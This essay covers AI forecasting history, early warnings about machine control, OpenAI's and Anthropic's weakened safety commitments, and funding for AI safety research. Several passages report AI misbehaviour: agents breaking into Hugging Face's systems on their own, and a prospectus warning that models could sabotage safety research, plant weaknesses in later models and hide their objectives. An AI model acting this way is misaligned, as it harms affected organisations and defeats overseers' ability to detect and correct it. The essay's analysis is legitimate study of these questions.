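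People disagree about how badly American researchers suffered. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that they had felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the previous one, "so they promised more", until ARPA cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Van Lente and Brown describe the same escalation of promises in other fields. But the National Research Council found that ARPA's money for the three main university laboratories did not "even diminish much" around 1970. Officials now wanted interim reports and military uses, partly because Congress had restricted the Pentagon's support for basic research during the Vietnam War. Money did move away from robotics after the Lighthill report, which may be what Moravec remembered.

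An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, and many histories date the first one from 1974 to 1980. Haigh doubts that it happened. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a poor measure of funding, but this growth suggests that interest in the field had not collapsed.

### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

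In the 1980s promoters mostly made a narrower promise about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order required, and said that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, roughly $500 million plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems, praised the project at its launch in Tokyo, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn that Japan would use it to dominate the world economy. Garvey regards this warning as a substitute for promises that funders no longer believed.

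In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on projects that included a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval air battles. Britain started a $500 million programme, and a European programme was to receive $1.5 billion over five years.

Some senior researchers warned that the boom might collapse. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale imagined that within five years the self-driving vehicles would fail, the start-ups would close and nobody would fund anything called AI. He said that some people called this the "AI winter". Much of this came true, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA abandoned its self-driving army vehicle at the end of 1987. Cheaper workstations destroyed the market for computers built specially to run AI programs. Companies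 that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire other experts to maintain the systems' rules. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this.

The National Research Council gives some figures for the booms and busts, though they do not form one continuous series.

| Funding | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's programme on understanding speech | $3 million a year for five years from 1971 | no further large programme until 1984 |
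| All US federal AI research | $105.6 million (1984) | $274 million (1988) |
| DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research | $35 million (1991) | $22 million (1996) |

AI funding fell in the 1990s but did not disappear. In 1995, DARPA also spent about $60 million on applied work in intelligent systems and software. Not every country followed the American pattern. The criticism of the early 1970s hardly affected German AI, according to Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*. The crash of the late 1980s did hurt it, but research institutes created during the boom survived.

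### Wiener, Good and the missing research

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* in 1960 that machines that learn can find strategies their programmers did not foresee. He added that they may act too fast for people to step in, so anyone who gives such a machine a goal must be sure it is the goal they really want. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out the intentions of the people who program it. But Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm if the instructions were badly chosen.

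In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this rapid improvement an "intelligence explosion", as MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

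Good was also a promoter who wanted the machine built soon. His dates were as bad as Simon's, and anyone who rejected them could reject his warning too. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

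Very little funded work followed. The National Research Council's history of federal support for AI describes no programme on keeping intelligent machines under control. The Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to improve the technology, move it into industry, train more scientists and build better research facilities. There may have been a little spending on control, since computer scientists studied how to prove that programs behave as specified, and a few AI researchers tried to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But the first large grants for AI safety came in 2015, half a century after Good's article.

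### The 2009 panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up Good's idea in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them leading researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

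*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. Horvitz and Selman also rejected the comparison with the biologists of 1975, who had faced sudden progress, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's pace "somewhat disappointing" given the hopes of earlier years.

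Although most of its members did not believe in the danger, the panel agreed that more safety research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years after the meeting, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. In 2014 Horvitz started a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. In its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) lists loss of control as a topic and asks what research would help and whether premature anxiety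 might slow useful work.

### Did broken promises discredit the warnings?

Failed promises can weaken warnings through reasonable inference or through stigma. People may infer from the failures that powerful machines and their dangers are a long way off. This is nearly the same as the rival explanation, that nobody had a reason to fund safety while systems were weak. Stigma would be a separate effect, because people would keep dismissing the subject out of embarrassment even after the evidence had changed.

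The timing is evidence against stigma as the main cause. Wiener and Good published their warnings before the ALPAC report, when the field's reputation was near its height, and no one set up a research programme then either. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people should do if machines became smarter than us and started to take over. He thought the problem was a long way off, if it ever came, because of "the I.Q. level of machines now in existence", not because of the field's broken promises. Federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988 without producing a programme on control.

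Garvey offers the best evidence on the other side. Between 1956 and 1963, more than 800 publications dealt with automation and its effects, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Garvey writes that fears about automation faded in the late 1960s as it became clear that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises. But these fears were about jobs, and it was sensible to stop fearing unemployment from machines that did not work.

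The 2009 panel fits both explanations to some extent. Its members mentioned their disappointed hopes, and Selman's word "over-hyped" suggests that they heard the warnings as more exaggeration. But if he is right that many researchers changed their minds within five years because machine perception had improved, the weakness of the systems had probably mattered more than the stigma, since a strong stigma should have lasted longer.

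A kind of stigma did survive in places. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length the risk of AI destroying humanity. One of the four reasons they suggested was that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational media coverage was "a deterrent for some academics". They drew on their knowledge of the field and did not measure this effect. Their explanation also concerns fiction more than failed forecasts, although the two are hard to separate. Minsky, for example, advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose murderous computer had the kind of intelligence AI researchers were promising at the time.

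Critch and Krueger also give three reasons unrelated to embarrassment. Human survival involves too many people for one researcher to pursue alone, computer scientists weren't in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do, and work relevant to extinction was easier to explain through smaller, more concrete problems.

The weakness of early AI systems only partly explains the lack of safety research. Brookhaven's scientists estimated the damage from a reactor accident before American utilities were running any large nuclear plant, and the genome project paid for ethics research before anyone had sequenced the human genome. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on abilities that computers did not yet have, and the forecasts that justified this spending could also have justified a small study of how to control the results. Most likely, nobody commissioned one because nobody had to. Simon,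 Minsky and Feigenbaum promised intelligence, and safety never became a requirement for AI programmes. Weak systems explain why safety research stayed small, and the lack of a requirement helps to explain why it was almost absent. Broken promises probably had a smaller effect, mostly on how politely people listened to warnings.

### When the forecasts were too low

Many people have concluded from this history that they should heavily discount claims about AI because earlier ones failed. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) argues that past promises often proved unrealistic, that gradual progress is more realistic to expect, and that people should treat new far-reaching promises "with great skepticism".

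The rule did badly over the following two years. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

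| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
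| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He blames his errors partly on expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again.

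The scoring is limited because it covers a short period and most of the surprises came from tests, mathematics and revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now were right. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades high-profile public predictions, and most of those it had settled by August 2026 were wrong. Of the five, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are very few, and the site picks the boldest claims. Its result is compatible with Todd's if the most confident promoters name dates that are too early while most other people expect too little.

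The discounting rule was always weaker than it looked, because it rests on a handful of people and lumps different methods together. Muehlhauser found only five forecasts of human-level AI made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971, and he concludes that the hype of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products. Simon and Minsky expected success from programs that followed explicit rules of logic. Today's systems learn from data through neural networks, an approach that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed in two sentences. The failure of rule-based programs is therefore weak evidence of how far neural networks will go.

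The sceptics who were right in the 1960s, including Claude Shannon and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, based their doubts on what the programs could do rather than on the field's reputation. Shannon argued that a computer can imitate another machine only if somebody can describe that machine in full detail, and nobody could describe the brain that way. Dreyfus criticised the methods of the time in 1965, and Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the critique weak, judged it largely correct. Examining the systems of 2025 in the same way gave good evidence of rapid progress, which people who relied on the old failures missed.

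It may also be a mistake to discount warnings about AI as heavily as promises. A minister who believes that only one in five bold forecasts about AI will come true would have little reason to buy shares at a price that assumes success, but very good reason to fund research on controlling the systems, because the research costs little compared with the harm if the forecast is right and nobody has prepared.

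Todd's scoring covers what AI can do, so it does not show that Wiener and Good were right about the danger. A very capable system might still be easy to control. But Wiener and Good argued about what would follow if people built machines of a certain power, so Good's missed dates never refuted them. The missed dates were a reason to think that the problem could wait, but progress since 2025 has made that reason much weaker. Critics of such warnings have other objections, including doubts about the motives of the companies that now issue them.

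## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety as part of the case for investment

Early AI researchers promised intelligence and said little about safety, so nobody had to deliver safety. OpenAI and Anthropic promised both, telling recruits, investors and the public that AI would bring enormous benefits but could also do enormous harm, and that they would handle it with care. If van Lente is right that promises turn into requirements, both companies should have found their safety commitments hard to drop. Several of those commitments were specific enough to check.

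### Great benefit and great danger

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Earlier that year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did, and to help that project instead.

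Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part.

Both chief executives later wrote essays about abundance. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that powerful AI could fit a century of progress in biology and medicine into a few years. He thought most people underestimated both the benefits and "how bad the risks could be". Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age" (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. A year later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", reusing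 Lewis Strauss's phrase about nuclear power.

### A fifth of the computing power

AI researchers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and test models, and companies ration these chips, so a safety team with money but no chips can do little. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the same period.

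Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI merged the team into its other research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2025), and he moved to Anthropic.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz, relaying the same reporting, said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

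One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The possible interpretations differed widely. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 units | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 units | 5 units | 20 units |
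| Most of it at the end | 1 unit | 17 units | 20 units |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team less than 1 unit before dissolving it and still have been on schedule. The pledge also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company were using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, safety would get only 2 per cent of the total even under the most generous reading. The genome project's ethics budget, by contrast, grew with the project because it was a share of each year's spending.

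In July 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company by telling a group of senators that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work in general, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computing for controlling superintelligent systems, and "safety work" is much broader and could include training a chatbot to follow instructions. Unless OpenAI publishes how much computing it uses for each purpose, outsiders cannot check whether it kept the promise on either reading.

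### What happened to OpenAI's other teams

In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, a column whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Since the team existed to promote the mission, closing it probably did little to reduce technical research.

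OpenAI's decision to disband its Preparedness team in August 2026 matters more. The team examined whether OpenAI's models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or break into other systems on their own. A month earlier, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI spread the team's duties across existing departments. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary in an international database of AI incidents, mentions concerns that the change would dilute oversight while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

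A company can close a safety team and continue its work in other departments, and safety staff who sit in product departments may have more influence on what the company releases. A month before the Preparedness team closed, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. But a separate team has a head who can defend its budget and complain when the company cuts it, as Leike did. Cuts are harder to see when the work is spread across departments, just as the Atomic Energy Commission's cuts to light-water research would have been hard to see in a single total for safety spending.

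OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The deletion need not change any research, but employees and critics now have one less promise to quote.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections that each level required. For example, a model that could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon would need stronger defences against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as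 requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of protection, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. But Anthropic never announced a pause while the commitment was in force. By 2024 the policy also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without similar protections.

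On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its policy would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic trigger with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with rules for outside review. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

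Anthropic's stated reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance, as Semafor reported. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

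These reasons are real, but all of them were foreseeable in 2023. Promising to pause requires no sacrifice when no competitor is close behind, so the promise only matters when competition is fierce. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, objected instead that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbot errors.

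The best argument for the change is that the original plan relied on rivals copying Anthropic's pledge and governments then making it compulsory. Rivals did publish similar frameworks, but governments did not require anyone to pause, so Anthropic would have been stopping alone. Outsiders may also learn more from regular risk reports than from a pause condition that had never been met. But under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop work if it found its protections inadequate, whereas now it publishes its assessment and then decides what to do. It can also keep rewriting the rules, and it lists three further versions between April and May 2026.

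Also in February 2026, Anthropic kept a different commitment by refusing to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic therefore does not always give way when a safety commitment hurts its business. The refusal lost it customers, while a pause might have lost it its place among the leading developers, and the two decisions suggest it was willing to risk only the first. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that the company had relaxed other limits on military work since 2024.

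### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

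Some of the warnings concern safety research. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could therefore damage the work meant to detect it, or plant weaknesses in later models. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline".

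Anthropic added that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, but went ahead with the sale. Reactor builders had the same problem in 1957 and pressed Congress for more coverage.

These passages are unusually frank, but they do not commit the company to do anything. American companies list risks partly because shareholders can sue them for hiding something important, and a long list gives some protection. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that investors still paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million of the 980 million shares itself, which comes to about $79 billion for the company before fees and about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold.

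The high price is weak evidence that investors thought the catastrophic risks were small. A shareholder can lose only what the shares cost, however much the company harms others. In the worst case, keeping the money in a bank would not have left the shareholder any better off. Investors therefore have little reason to pay less to account for the full harm of a catastrophe, and one cannot tell from a share price whether a company is being careful enough.

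Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month.

OpenAI has not listed its shares. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft filing to the regulator, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), so the public cannot yet read what it would tell investors about safety. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave another reason, saying the company had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment", as quoted by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public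 this year*. Both reasons may be true. By giving the second, Altman also conceded that a listing could get in the way of safety work, at least for a time.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

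The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts. Nate Soares, who thinks companies should not build superintelligent AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. The breadth of the list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up cannot agree on what the company should do instead. A few signatories also have competing businesses, such as Igor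 Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival lab xAI and now runs another AI company.

The charges against Anthropic vary in strength. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the organisers accuse Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. This accusation points to a real tension, since Anthropic told the same investors that models doing its research might undermine its safety work. Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause, but the signatories' claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair to the February revision, which the company announced and its executives explained to the press.

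The lobbying charge depends partly on a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That criticism is serious, but it does not show that Anthropic wrote the bill for selfish reasons.

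The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Its promise to be careful had become a requirement in van Lente's sense, since critics could hold Anthropic to a standard that they did not apply to companies that had promised less. If only companies that make safety promises face criticism for breaking them, other companies may decide to promise nothing.

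The nearest thing to a reply came ten days later, when an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety". The aim was to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get others to compete on safety. The spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to this vision, but did not address the individual charges.

### What a reputation for safety brings in, and what it costs

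A reputation for safety helped Anthropic hire. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Leike, who thought OpenAI had neglected safety, also joined. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, followed in August 2024 but left within months.

Anthropic's focus on safety also attracted early investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. It is less clear whether the focus on safety attracts customers. Businesses that handle sensitive data may prefer a supplier with a careful image, but they also want the model that does the job best, and it is hard to separate these two reasons for buying. Staff, investment and sales all support more safety research, along with much else.

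Success then changes who has a say in the company. Tallinn would probably welcome a delay for safety, but someone who bought shares in November 2026 may only want them to rise. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It is legally a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits. They can therefore accept a costly delay, but they don't have to. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports critics' view that being a public company would test its commitment to that mission.

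The pressure would exist even if nobody were greedy. AI companies commit to spending on chips and data centres years ahead, and rely on income from the next model to pay for them. If a company pauses, it still has to pay those bills, but without the new model's income. Employees whose pay includes shares also lose money, and some may leave for a rival. American utilities were in a similar position when they had spent most of the cost of a reactor before the government decided whether to let it run. The more a company has invested in going ahead, the stronger the evidence of danger it will want before stopping.

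This explains why the two companies broke similar promises. OpenAI's pledge would have taken chips away from products, and Anthropic's could have held back its next model. Publishing reports and running tests cost far less, and both companies have continued to do both.

The timing does not prove that investors caused either retreat. OpenAI failed to deliver the computing power it had promised long before it planned a listing, and Anthropic changed its policy nine months before its own listing. Competition for customers and talent would have pushed both companies the same way even without public listings.

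### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders assume that other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic stopped, they argue, the danger would remain and the field would lose one of its more careful developers.

They can point to several benefits of staying. Some problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study the problems. If newer systems are better at hiding their objectives, as Anthropic told its investors, experiments on older ones may miss this. A leading company can also influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks like Anthropic's within nine months of the original, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small research group without a product would have found it much harder to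 have that influence. A company also needs to have something a government wants before it can refuse that government's request.

Anthropic's history gives the premise some support. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

A careful company has to weigh the benefits of competing against the harm from adding another competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it competes and has an even chance of leading, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But its presence may make everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 3 percentage points whoever leads, the risk is 18 per cent and competing is still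 worthwhile. If it adds 6, the risk is 21 per cent and staying out would have been safer.

The answer also depends on how much safer the careful company is. If its lead would cut the risk only from 20 to 18 per cent, and it has an even chance of leading, the average risk is 19 per cent, and a small amount of extra hurry would cancel the gain. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Mowshowitz adds that the answer depends heavily on how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic looks good if care and competence are enough to solve it. If the problem is far harder, having the most careful company in the lead may not save anyone, and more time would help more than a better leader.

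People have used this argument before. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first, so he helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI, so they started their own company. Each group may have been right about its predecessor, but together they turned one leading developer into three. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic could now use the same reasoning to start a fourth.

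The argument for staying in the race is sound only if a careful company would stop at some point. Otherwise it justifies every step needed to keep up with less careful companies. Anthropic set such a point in advance in its 2023 policy. Since February 2026, it has left itself to decide, with competitors close behind, whether its lead is large enough and the danger great enough to wait.

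## Who pays for independent AI safety research

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One of them, Redwood Research, is a non-profit funded by donations. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the grant to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research outside the labs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

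Researchers inside a lab have chips, colleagues and early access to new models, but they work for the company whose product they are judging, and the company can close their team. Researchers outside the labs mostly need a donor. The largest donors made their money in technology, and a growing share of what they expect to give depends on the value of AI companies.

### From Musk's gift to the FTX bankruptcy

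Elon Musk made the first large gift, giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, started its AI risk programme in 2016. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that it had made $330 million of grants in the field by 2023.

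In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn pays for, spent about $30 million. The main American public programme, which the US National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024, relied on Open Philanthropy for $5 million of its $20 million.

For a few months in 2022 the field had another big funder, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it through his foundation in February. By August it had awarded about $32 million for AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell University. At that pace it would have given more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

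FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Grantees could expect no further grants, and many who had received money after 11 August had to return it as part of the bankruptcy. An organisation that had hired somebody in September could therefore owe money it had already spent on wages. The $32 million figure may be too high, because it counts awards that the fund may not have paid in full.

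The field kept growing, probably because its other large donors had made their fortunes elsewhere, Moskovitz from Facebook and Tallinn from Skype. Campos and Schiff still treat the episode as a warning that a movement funded by a few rich people takes on those people's risks. They suggest that a broader base of support would make the movement more resilient.

### What funders expect to give in 2026

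Philanthropic spending on AI safety has since grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

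The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) surveyed the other funders in July, and Manifund's updated version (2026) gives the position on 1 November. Manifund is a donation platform and one of the smaller funders on its own list. The table compares the two forecasts for 2026 and includes the 2025 figures from the November version.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, made in July | Forecast for 2026, made in November |
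|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish pooled fund | no figure | not listed | $100 million |
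| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | $64 million |
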